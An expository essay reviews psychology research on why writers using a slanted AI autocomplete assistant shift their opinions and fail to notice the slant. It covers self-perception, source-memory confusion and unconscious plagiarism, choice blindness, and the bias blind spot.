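An assistant that waits to be asked would at least give the writer time to pause, so she might think of her own reasons first. But a slanted assistant can also wait to be asked, and its suggestions can be relevant and easy to edit, so the writer has the same reasons to feel in control. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the social media experiment and the interviews, told Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, that co-writing doesn't really feel like being persuaded. People in a debate know that someone is trying to change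 their mind and can be on guard, but a writer accepting a sentence she agrees with has no obvious reason to be.

### Writers who saw the tilt

Bhat and colleagues' interviews are more mixed than their summary, which says that participants "did not notice the AI's influence". One participant, who disagreed with the positive assistant they were using, remarked on how positive the suggestions were, called them "skewed in its agenda" and set out to replace them with something much more negative. Another found a suggestion more negative than they wanted to be.

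Some participants resisted the assistant for reasons other than slant. Three found it mainly intrusive, but only one objected to its opinions. Another, a trained writer, complained that it jumped to examples too early, and the third found it unoriginal. People like these may keep a slant out of their essays without detecting it.

A few participants described how their writing had drifted. One had planned to write mostly about the positives of social media but ended up accepting critical suggestions. When reviewing the session, this person listed the subjects the assistant had steered toward (fake news, mental health and harassment) and defended the result, saying "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" This participant could now see the pattern but still applied the agreement test. Another said that a suggestion had made them think more about the cons and less about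 the pros.

It is hard to know how much of this participants noticed while writing. The replay showed each suggestion beside the sentence that followed it, and the interviewer's guide included questions about similarities between the two and whether there had been "any inspiration". Some participants may have recognized the influence only because the interview drew their attention to it. If so, they would have had the information while writing but not made the connection.

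Writers can also foresee influence in general terms. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), participants expected AI suggestions to affect their style and arguments even if they tried to avoid it. They welcomed this influence when they were stuck and disliked it when they already had strong ideas. But writers can expect to be influenced without knowing in which direction, and the people who most welcome suggestions have the fewest ideas of their own to compare them with.

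### Why opinions change afterwards

Selection explains how an essay becomes lopsided, but it doesn't by itself explain why the writer's opinion also shifts. The teacher could hand in a five-to-one essay and still be undecided. Psychologists have argued for decades about why people come to believe what they write, and the three main explanations differ on whether noticing a slant would help prevent this.

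The best-known mechanism is cognitive dissonance. People who act against their beliefs feel uncomfortable, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction* describes the standard account, in which a person has to notice the discomfort and trace it to what she did. *Motivated explanation* adds that she must trace it to her own free choice rather than an outside cause. A writer who noticed the slant could blame the assistant, so noticing should make her less likely to change her beliefs. But dissonance seems a poor fit for most co-writing, because a writer who accepts only sentences she agrees with has little to feel uncomfortable about.

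Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, does not rely on the discomfort. It holds that people who are unsure what they think infer it from what they have done, much as an observer would. *An Attitude Strength and Self-Perception Framework* says this happens only when a person has a weak sense of her own attitude and has acted freely. The undecided teacher would conclude from her essay that she favours tests. Feeling in control would make the essay look like evidence of her own opinion. If she realized that the assistant had offered only one side, she would have much less reason to infer her opinion from the essay. *Optimizing the ingredients for imagery-based interpretation bias modification for depressed mood* describes an experiment in which people chose blindly between holiday destinations. They came to prefer the one they had picked, but only if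 they believed that they, rather than a computer, had made the choice.

The third explanation is biased scanning. Someone who argues for a position looks mainly for arguments that support it, and her opinion afterwards reflects the arguments she has in mind. An assistant could do much of that searching for her. Noticing the slant would then help little on its own, since she could know that her arguments were one-sided and still be unable to think of others without looking for them. The direct evidence for biased scanning is mixed. In *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy*, people preparing to argue against their own view listened mainly to arguments for the assigned side when they had time for only half the material, but turned first to arguments for their own side when they had time for all of it.

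According to Greenwald (1975), dissonance theory implies that reminding people of their original opinion should increase dissonance and make them change it more, while self-perception theory implies that they should change it less because they no longer need to infer what they think. Early experiments produced conflicting results, which Laird and a co-author attribute to timing in *Awareness and attitude change in the forced-compliance paradigm*. Students changed their attitudes if the reminder came after they had drawn a conclusion about their present view, but not if it came earlier. The result for the early reminder fits self-perception theory, though the study had only 45 students.

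A much larger experiment counts against the classic versions of both theories. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories. Some had to write in favour of an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees. Others did the same after a reminder that they were free to refuse. A third group argued for other policies. Both groups that wrote for the unpopular policy moved toward it about twice as far as the third group. The reminder made no difference, though under both classic theories free choice should matter. The test was imperfect because, although the reminded students felt freer on average, the two groups' answers about how free they felt overlapped a good deal.

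Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, which Vaidis and colleagues treat as evidence against self-perception theory. But the most uncomfortable students ended up least favourable to the policy, which is also hard to explain with dissonance theory, unless those who had changed their minds no longer felt uncomfortable by the time they answered. The researchers couldn't rule out that students had persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. This explanation is close to biased scanning and requires neither discomfort nor free choice.

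These students also knew which side they were arguing for, because the experimenter had told them, and their opinions moved anyway. If co-writing works the same way, a writer who notices the slant may still be persuaded by the arguments she develops. That would fit the failure of the warnings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, and also the weaker effect of reading the assistant's arguments as a list. The comparison isn't exact, since the students had to come up with every argument themselves, while a writer with an assistant can accept one by pressing a key.

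## Remembering which ideas came from the AI

A writer who misses an assistant's slant while writing could still notice it later. Suppose the teacher rereads her essay after a week and finds five arguments for standardized tests and one against. If she remembers that the assistant supplied all five, she has reason to suspect it of slant. But if she mistakenly remembers three as her own, it will seem to her that the assistant added only two and that she favoured tests all along.

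### How people infer where an idea came from

People often have to work out where a memory came from, for instance whether they locked the door or only meant to. Psychologists call this source monitoring. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposes that memories carry no label of origin, and that people infer the source from what a memory contains. People tend to remember a colleague's remark along with her voice and the room she said it in, and an idea of their own along with some trace of the effort of thinking it up. When these details are faint, they go by how familiar the idea feels or whether it sounds like something they would have thought.

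Co-writing weakens all of these clues. An accepted suggestion looks the same on the page as the sentences around it, and it arrived in the same session, on the same subject, seconds after something the writer typed herself. She also put effort into reading it, weighing it and perhaps changing it, which is much of what she does with her own sentences. Plausibility doesn't help much either, because she mostly kept suggestions she agreed with, and those sound like her.

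Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) add in *The AI Memory Gap* that when people find something easy to read, they tend to take that as a sign that they produced it. Language models write text that is very easy to read.

People remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read or heard, so the writer should recall her own arguments more readily than the assistant's. But she can remember an idea without remembering where it came from. Zindulka and colleagues cite an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out material from the experimenter, and later mixed up the sources of much of it.

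### Claiming other people's ideas

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy ran the first experiments on this kind of error in 1989. They had people in groups take turns naming examples of a category, such as kinds of bird. Each person then tried to write down the answers they had given, and then to add new ones that nobody had given. According to a summary from Kellogg's book *The Psychology of Writing*, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), the groups had four members, 75% of participants listed someone else's answer as their own at least once, and 70% offered an old answer as a new one. These errors still made up a small share of all answers. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) reports that they were most common when people tried to add new answers, where the rate was 9%.

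Psychologists call this unconscious plagiarism, but some of Brown and Murphy's participants may have known they were guessing. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that participants had to write down as many answers as they had originally given, so someone who remembered only three of her four still had to write a fourth. In later experiments, people could leave lines blank but still claimed other people's ideas.

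People can also unknowingly plagiarize a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a "computer partner" finding words in puzzles. When these people tried to recall their own words or find new ones, they plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants.

People also make more of these errors when they are focused on something else. Elliman describes experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks in which people confused sources more often while thinking up new solutions to a problem than while judging where each idea came from. They made fewer errors when told to pay attention to sources. A writer working on an essay is also thinking up ideas, and usually nobody has told her to keep track of where they come from.

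### Why improving an idea makes it feel like one's own

In Brown and Murphy's experiment, people heard each idea once and did nothing with it. *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (Stark, Perfect and Newstead, 2005) tested what happens when people think about an idea after hearing it. Groups of four took turns suggesting unusual uses for everyday objects. Participants then imagined and rated a quarter of the ideas, wrote down improvements to another quarter, heard another quarter again and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall the ideas they had suggested themselves.

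Imagining and improving helped people remember their own ideas equally well, but only improving made them more likely to claim someone else's ideas as their own. Elliman summarizes a later experiment by Stark and Perfect in which people claimed 8.8% of the other group members' ideas that they had improved, 3.3% of those they had imagined and 3.1% of those they had heard again.

*Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) repeated the test with 27 students and found a larger effect. Each student improved twelve of the other members' ideas, imagined another twelve and left another twelve alone. Students later claimed as their own about 1.4 of the ideas they had improved, 0.5 of those they had imagined and 0.3 of those they had left alone. They also correctly recalled about 2.4 of their own four improved ideas, so more than a third of the improved ideas they listed as their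 own were somebody else's. In earlier work by the same researchers, people claimed up to 13 times as many ideas when they had improved them on two occasions as when they had not improved them.

Improving an idea changes several things about it, and the researchers tested these one at a time:

- Improved ideas are richer in detail. But when people imagined ideas that someone else had already improved, they claimed no more of them than usual.
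- Improved ideas may simply be better. Perfect and Stark told people that judges had rated their group's ideas, and made up the ratings. The number of improvements predicted how often people claimed an idea, and the rating did not.
- People may trust an idea more if it comes from an expert. Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, had a partner pose as an expert or a novice, and this made no difference to how often people claimed the partner's ideas when recalling their own.
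- People may fit an idea to their own lives as they improve it. But the 27 students claimed ideas just as often if they had improved them for use by someone over 65.

The remaining explanation is the act of improving. To improve an idea, a person has to think something up, and a week later she can easily mistake her memory of doing that for a memory of having had the original idea. Someone who pictures an idea remembers a picture instead, which is easier to tell apart from a memory of having had the idea.

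Participants in Bhat and colleagues' interviews who reworked the assistant's sentences were improving them, roughly as these students improved ideas. A writer who accepts a sentence with one keypress is closer to the people who only heard the idea again. If the results carry over to AI suggestions, writers who rework them carefully will be the most likely to remember them later as their own. These writers may also feel the most in control, as people who edit suggestions tend to.

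A small edit may have a small effect, though. The students wrote three improvements to each idea, which takes much more thought than deleting a word. Elliman also reports an experiment by Preston and Wegner in which feeling effort while working on a problem made people more likely to take credit for a solution that wasn't theirs.

People do not always err in their own favour, either. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of people generate ideas and then asked them to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. People listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than they listed their partner's as their own. Hollins and colleagues describe an exception in Perfect and colleagues' experiment with the supposed expert. In that experiment, people gave away ideas more often than they claimed them if they had left the ideas alone, but did the reverse if they had improved them.

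### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people confuse their own ideas with a chatbot's. They recruited 184 people in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans, and wrote each idea as a few keywords. They then wrote one sentence about each of their 40 ideas.

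Participants had a chatbot for half of the problems when thinking of ideas, and for half of the ideas when writing sentences. When they entered ideas with the chatbot's help, they had to paste in its text and could delete parts of it but not type. The idea and the sentence could each come from the participant alone or from work with the AI, which made four combinations.

About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the original keywords and mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than a tenth had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

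| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model. The overall observed rates were somewhat lower, at 65.8% for ideas and 72.8% for sentences.

When people had put an AI idea into their own words, they correctly attributed it to the AI only 38% of the time and otherwise claimed it as their own. Guessing would have given 50%. This is surprisingly poor, because the chatbot was available either for all five ideas on a problem or for none. A participant who remembered using it for the ocean problem would have been right about all five ocean ideas.

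The researchers report the effects as changes in odds, which can make them sound larger than they are. Compared with working entirely alone, taking the idea from the AI lowered the odds of correctly remembering the source of the sentence by 65%, and taking the sentence from the AI lowered them by 63%. In the table, accuracy falls from 91.5% to 79% and 80%, respectively. The odds of correctly remembering the source of the idea fell by 95% when the idea came from the AI and by 86% when the sentence did.

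Because of the label "with AI", the study may also have scored some correct answers as wrong. A participant could have typed her own idea into the chatbot, pasted back its tidier version and later said, with some justification, that the idea was hers. The study does not show how often this happened.

Participants were still confident in their answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 80 when they judged the source of AI ideas they had written up themselves, and 85 for work they had done entirely alone. For the AI ideas, they were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a writer who feels sure that an idea was hers has little reason to trust that feeling. Participants also overestimated the total number of sources they had identified correctly, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

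### Why mixed work is hardest to trace

People did worst when the idea and the sentence had different sources. A simple explanation is that they used the sentence in front of them as a clue to where the idea came from. Someone who recognizes a sentence as her own will tend to assume that the idea was hers too, which is right only when both came from the same source.

The sensitivity and criterion measures from signal detection theory allow a check on this. Count it as a hit when someone correctly says that an idea came from the AI, and as a false alarm when she says so about her own idea. The table then gives these results:

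| Who wrote the sentence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 0.38 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 0.87 |
| Participant with AI | 0.79 | 0.36 | 1.2 | −0.23 |

People were about equally good at telling AI ideas from their own whether they had written the sentence themselves or used the AI for it. But they needed much more evidence to credit the AI with an idea when they had written the sentence themselves. Much of the 92% success rate for work done entirely alone must therefore come from a habit of answering "mine", since people gave that answer 62% of the time even when it was wrong.

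The same calculation for the source of the sentence gives a sensitivity of 2.0 to 2.2, almost twice as high. Zindulka and colleagues offer a likely reason. Participants could see the sentence's wording and style again, and 58% said they had used style to decide. An idea without its original words has few such details and feels like one's own thought.

The improvement effect could also have led participants to claim AI ideas as their own, since writing a sentence about an idea developed it, much as the students developed each other's uses for a brick. But improvement alone can't explain why people credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas when it had helped with the sentence. Using the sentence as a clue to whose idea it was explains both errors.

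The important case for slant is an AI idea that the writer has put in their own words, because reactive writing often produces these. An analyst does the same thing when she restates an AI agent's argument in her own report.

Autocomplete may make it even harder than this chatbot did for writers to remember which ideas came from the AI. Participants had to copy from the chatbot's separate panel, which gave them something distinctive to remember, whereas autocomplete puts suggestions directly into the sentence. But a writer who spends an afternoon on one essay has fewer ideas to keep track of than someone who produces 40 ideas in a single session.

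### Separating memory from guessing

A correct answer about a source can come from memory or from a lucky guess. Psychologists separate the two with multinomial models, which split each answer into steps and give each step a probability. A simple version for co-writing has three:

1. The writer recognizes an item from her session with probability D.
2. If she recognizes it, she remembers its source with probability d. (This d is a probability and has nothing to do with the sensitivity d′.)
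3. If she doesn't remember the source, she guesses "mine" with probability g, and "the AI's" otherwise.

To claim an AI item as her own, a writer has to recognize it, fail to remember its source and then guess wrongly. The probability of this is:

P(claims an AI item) = D × (1 − d) × g

In an invented case where D is 0.9, d is 0.5 and g is 0.7, she recognizes and claims 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.32, of the AI's items. The opposite mistake requires her to guess "the AI's" for one of her own items. That guess has a probability of 0.3, so she attributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.14, of her own items to the AI.

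| Invented case | Says "mine" | Says "the AI's" | Does not recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI item | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Own item | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Her memory is equally good for her own items and the AI's. She takes credit for the AI's items more often than she credits the AI with hers only because she tends to guess "mine". If g were 0.3, the two error rates would be reversed. She also appears to remember more than she does, because she names the right source for 65% of the AI items she recognizes but remembers the source of only half.

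Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data. Participants recognized about 86% of both the ideas and the sentences. They remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognized and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess the source, they said "mine" 57% of the time for ideas and 40% for sentences.

With these estimates, the formula predicts that people would claim about 30% of the AI's ideas as their own and attribute about 23% of their own ideas to the AI. For sentences, they would claim about 13% and attribute about 20% to the AI. People seem more willing to credit the AI with sentences than with ideas, and the result for sentences resembles the generosity that Hollins and colleagues found.

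But the model uses a single guessing tendency for all ideas, and the results above suggest that people guessed differently depending on who had written the sentence. Zindulka and colleagues tried to model ideas and sentences together, but that model didn't fit. The separate models also failed to reproduce how answers to the same item were related. The 30% is therefore an average across very different cases, since people claimed far more of the AI's ideas when they had written the sentence and far fewer when the AI had helped with it.

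### Knowing the source but leaving it out

Writers may also fail to credit an AI whose contribution they remember well. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. As Zindulka and colleagues describe it, people felt little ownership of text an AI produced for them but still did not publicly name the AI as its author. People also tend to give an AI less credit than a human writer.

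A teacher might leave AI out of her essay because she chose not to mention it or because she forgot that it contributed, and the finished essay looks the same either way. But if she remembers that the assistant wrote her third paragraph, she can still go back and check whether its suggestions were one-sided, which won't occur to her if she believes the paragraph was her own idea.

The two problems also need different remedies. Requiring disclosure or rewarding honesty might change what the first writer says, but would help much less with the second. Stark and colleagues offered participants money for avoiding plagiarism, but improving someone else's idea still led people to claim it as their own. By Elliman's account, the errors fell slightly, but 75% of participants still listed at least one idea that wasn't theirs, and nobody earned the reward. A record of which passages came from the AI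 would help the forgetful writer, but unless it also kept the AI's suggestions, it would miss any idea she had put into her own words.

### Remembering the source does not reveal the slant

Even a writer who remembers every suggestion the assistant made may not notice that they were slanted. She can agree with all of them without thinking of the arguments the assistant left out.

Few participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study called the assistant unbalanced, even in the same session, so source confusion is unlikely to be the main reason people miss a slant at the time. Source confusion matters more later, when someone looks back at an essay, or at an opinion she has held for a month, and wonders where it came from.

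None of the memory experiments described here measured slant. Zindulka and colleagues deliberately chose problems that would not seem opinionated, such as how a company could protect its staff from phishing emails, and the earlier experiments asked people to solve word puzzles or think of uses for a brick. The closest result on a contested subject comes from Jakesch and colleagues, who found that a slanted assistant shifted what people remembered having believed before. That finding doesn't show whether people also forget who supplied the arguments.

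When the subject is contested, writers might find it easier to remember where some ideas came from. A writer who opposes the death penalty and finds an argument for it in her notes can infer that it wasn't hers. Some of Zindulka and colleagues' participants reasoned this way, asking themselves whether they could have come up with an idea. But this only works for arguments the writer disagrees with, and she probably rejected most of those. The same reasoning would lead her to think that the arguments she agreed with and kept were her own.

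An experiment could test this by giving some people a slanted assistant and others a balanced one, then asking a week later where each argument came from and whether the assistant had favoured a side. If source confusion hides slant, people who remember more of the sources should be better at judging whether their assistant was slanted. But those people might just have better memories or have paid more attention, so the researchers could show a random half of the participants which arguments came from the AI before asking about the slant.

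## Judging the same material as one's own and as someone else's

A writer who forgets that the assistant supplied an argument will judge it as her own, and people tend to go easier on their own arguments than on other people's. Comparing writers with readers can't measure this leniency, because the two groups also differ in what they know and believe about the subject. Psychologists have tested for it more cleanly by keeping the material the same and changing only whose it appears to be. Their experiments did not involve AI writing assistants, and most concerned faults other than slant, such as invalid reasoning or racial bias.

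### One's own argument under another name

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain it. Participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers switched the labels, presenting the participant's own answer and explanation as someone else's and an answer they had not given as theirs.

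When the researchers described the switch afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. That figure is probably too high, since only about a third of those who said so could identify the problem it affected. The researchers excluded all of them. The rest, who had apparently taken their own argument for a stranger's, rejected it 56% of the time. They rejected 66% of the arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed the switch, and the others rejected 69% of their arguments for invalid answers and 43% of those for valid ones.

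The second experiment also tested how carefully people check an argument while producing it. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to argue for it and could change it if the argument didn't hold up. Only 23 of 164 changed their answer, and participants abandoned valid answers about as often as invalid ones (13% and 17%). Seeing the problem again and writing out their reasoning had not helped them tell good answers from bad. They could do this only when their own argument was presented as someone else's. Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness, because people seem to scrutinize arguments only when they take them to be other people's.

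The result is harder to interpret than it looks. People who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the switch, so the analysis left out many of the better reasoners. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of those who remained were not paying much attention. The screen also gave a hint to participants whose own answer was invalid, because the answer now marked as theirs was the valid one. They may have recognized it as right without finding any flaw in the argument against it.

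A bigger problem for studying ownership is that the switch changed two things at once. The argument now seemed to come from a stranger, and it contradicted the answer participants believed they had given. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge this. Their prediction was about arguments whose conclusion people disagree with, and they compare the result to earlier findings that people examine an argument only superficially when they accept its conclusion.

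Some evidence suggests that the disagreement mattered more than whose name was on the argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people gave similar ratings to equally strong arguments, whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. But both sources were other people, so the experiment didn't test whether people judge their own arguments differently.

The two explanations lead to different advice for the teacher with the lopsided essay on testing. If a stranger's name is enough to make people careful, she could ask any colleague to check the essay for slant. But if people become careful because they disagree with what they're reading, a colleague who shares her view of testing might do no better than she did.

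### Defending answers one never gave

Trouche and colleagues borrowed their trick from research on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that they got something other than what they chose. Choice blindness experiments work in the opposite direction, presenting people with something that isn't theirs as if it were.

In the best-known version, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% if later reports of having noticed are included.

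The others explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those people gave for their real choices. Some explanations could only have been invented on the spot. For example, one person praised a woman's dark hair after picking the blonde. A few still fitted the original choice. For example, one person holding a picture of a solemn face said they had liked her smile.

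Because people may not care much which of two strangers they find prettier, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same thing with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. As participants turned the page, a lightly glued slip peeled away and uncovered reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read two of the reversed statements aloud and explain their ratings.

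Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, generally assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants let at least one reversal stand, and three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original view was extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of reversals when they had chosen the very end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals.

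*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment from the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. While a participant answered 12 questions that divided the two main coalitions, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers favouring the other side, then stuck it over the participant's own. The experimenter altered an average of almost seven answers for each of the 113 people in this condition. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of them accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp.

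Their voting intentions then moved toward that camp by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with less than 2 points for 47 people whose answers the researchers had not changed. One in ten switched their support from one coalition to the other. About half of those whose intentions didn't move said they were ignoring the score because of their ideology or how they had voted before.

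Participants marked their voting intentions at the end of the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted. Later studies are mixed on whether such a change happens at all. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about people's own survey answers made them see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people can come to prefer the option they were tricked into accepting, but the studies it describes measured this within seconds.

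Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom had participants choose between pictures of faces or abstract patterns, then switched the chosen picture for the rejected one. In a later memory test, participants often remembered the switched picture as the one they had picked. This resembles the way people later claim an AI's idea as their own, except that these participants had first rejected the picture they later remembered choosing.

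A writer who accepts an assistant's suggestion is in a less extreme position than these participants, because she saw the sentence, agreed to it and can reread it. But if people can fluently defend an opinion they have just rejected, she should easily be able to defend one she merely went along with. If she can give good reasons for a paragraph, that is therefore poor evidence that she held the view before the assistant suggested it.

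Choice blindness experiments don't show that people will miss a slant in work they produced with AI. The participants missed a substitution, and most of their reversed answers were no more one-sided than the originals. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to judge the same answers when presented as someone else's, so the experiments can't show whether people would have been more critical of them.

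### Looking inward at oneself and outward at others

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross introduced the term for people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. They described eight biases, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, to 24 Stanford students. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and the average American's at 6.8. A second group of 30 students also rated themselves less biased than their classmates, though by a smaller margin. This second comparison matters because students at a selective university might be right to think they differ from the average American.

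But the second group thought themselves at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues point out that people notice these failings in themselves, either at the time or when the deadline passes. In a survey that fitted this idea, 76 airport travellers claimed to be less susceptible than other travellers only to biases that people rarely notice themselves committing. Those biases were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so vanity could explain some of the pattern.

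In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on a set of personality traits. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. When asked how an objective measure would rate them, only 24% of the 79 said less favorably, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some were no doubt right, since some people really are more considerate than average, but the study could not show which ones.

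The closest study to a like-for-like comparison used 20 pairs of students. Both students in each pair took a test of "social intelligence". The researchers invented the scores, telling one student they had done well and the other they had done badly, and then asked how valid the test was. In 15 pairs, the student with the better score thought the test more valid. The researchers explained this bias to the students in these pairs and showed them both sets of answers. The students then rated how much the score had influenced each opinion of the test on a seven-point scale, giving 4.3 for their partner's opinion and 3.6 for their own.

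Almost all of that difference came from students with high scores, who rated their partner's bias at 5.0 and their own at 3.7. Students with low scores saw about as much bias in themselves as in their partner. These ratings may have been partly accurate, because low scorers rejected the test more firmly than high scorers endorsed it, and an impartial judge might also have suspected them of more bias. Because the two opinions in each pair differed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of whose opinion it was from the effect of how biased it looked.

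According to Pronin (2007), the blind spot has two main sources apart from the wish to think well of oneself. One is that people rely heavily on introspection when they judge themselves. They search their thoughts for a biased motive and find none, because bias mostly operates unconsciously. They can't search other people's thoughts, so they judge those people by their actions. The other source is the belief that one sees things as they are, which makes anyone who disagrees seem biased.

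Introspection would mislead the teacher in this way. She would correctly remember that she never meant to favour the tests, while a reader who doesn't know her intentions can judge only the lopsided essay.

The survey questions may help to create at least some of these findings. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) suspect this in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, although they found the usual gap in two experiments with 1,057 people. In a typical survey, people read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people generally, and are then asked whether the average person shows it. They may say yes only because they believe the description, which doesn't imply that they show the bias themselves.

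In support, Mandel and colleagues report that people's ratings of others varied less than their ratings of themselves and were more often above the midpoint of the scale (74% compared with 50% in the first experiment). This is fairly weak support. The second pattern nearly restates the blind spot, and self-ratings might vary more because people know how they differ from one another. The explanation also works less well for the pairs of students, who judged one particular partner instead of people in general.

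### The same ratings under an algorithm's name

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, kept the material the same. They ran nine experiments, which Callahan (2024), in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?*, says involved more than 6,000 people. In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings. Each listing showed a star rating and a host's name chosen to sound distinctively white or African American.

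The researchers then explained that a host's race can bias such ratings and showed each participant a set of ratings. One group saw their own ratings, correctly labelled. Two other groups also saw their own ratings, but one was led to believe that an algorithm had made them and the other that another person had. A fourth group saw the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their choices. Everyone judged on a seven-point scale how likely it was that race had influenced the ratings.

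Participants saw more racial bias in their own ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in another person's. The researchers found the same pattern for bias by age, gender and attractiveness, using profiles of drivers as well as hosts. The pattern also held when participants could earn a bonus by matching another person's judgement of the same ratings, so a wish to look good to the researchers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

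This is better evidence than the logic problems that ownership itself matters, because attributing the ratings to an algorithm did not turn them into a view the participant opposed. Morewedge (2024), in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, offers the same explanation as Pronin, that people search their own thoughts for bias but judge an algorithm by the pattern of its decisions. He adds that blaming an algorithm is more comfortable than blaming oneself. Participants who showed the largest bias blind spot on a separate measure were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

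In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm, and those ratings ended up less biased than the ones they knew were their own.

Participants in these experiments had produced the bias themselves, and they recognized it more readily when an algorithm seemed responsible. The teacher's situation is the reverse, because her AI assistant produced the slant but the essay has her name on it. If the result carries over, having her name on the essay would make the slant harder for her to see, and calling the essay "a text written with AI" might help her see it.

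However, two features of the experiments made bias easier to detect than it would be in writing. The researchers named the bias to look for, while a writer has to work out for herself that an essay about testing can neglect family income. They also showed the ratings together in a summary, which makes a preference for white hosts easier to see than it would be in a single decision. A writer has no such summary unless someone counts the essay's arguments. Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* reports that Morewedge considers the work to be at an early stage.

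### When both sides see a hostile slant

Outsiders looking at the same text often disagree about which way it leans when they care about the subject. They would tend to agree if judging others only made people more observant. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students identical television coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut. Each group thought that the programmes, and the people who made them, were biased against its own side. The study involved 144 students, according to PsyBlog's *Media Bias Seems Greater When You Care About The Issue*.

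Vallone and colleagues suggest that the groups disagreed about what fair coverage would have been, because each began from its own view of who was in the right. They also suggest that the groups perceived and remembered the coverage differently, with each recalling more negative references to its own side. People on opposing sides may therefore differ even when counting the arguments in a text.

Ross explained the first of these to The Washington Post with an analogy. If one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will call someone biased for saying it is grey. The newspaper adds that openly partisan sources usually draw fewer accusations of bias than reports that cover both sides.

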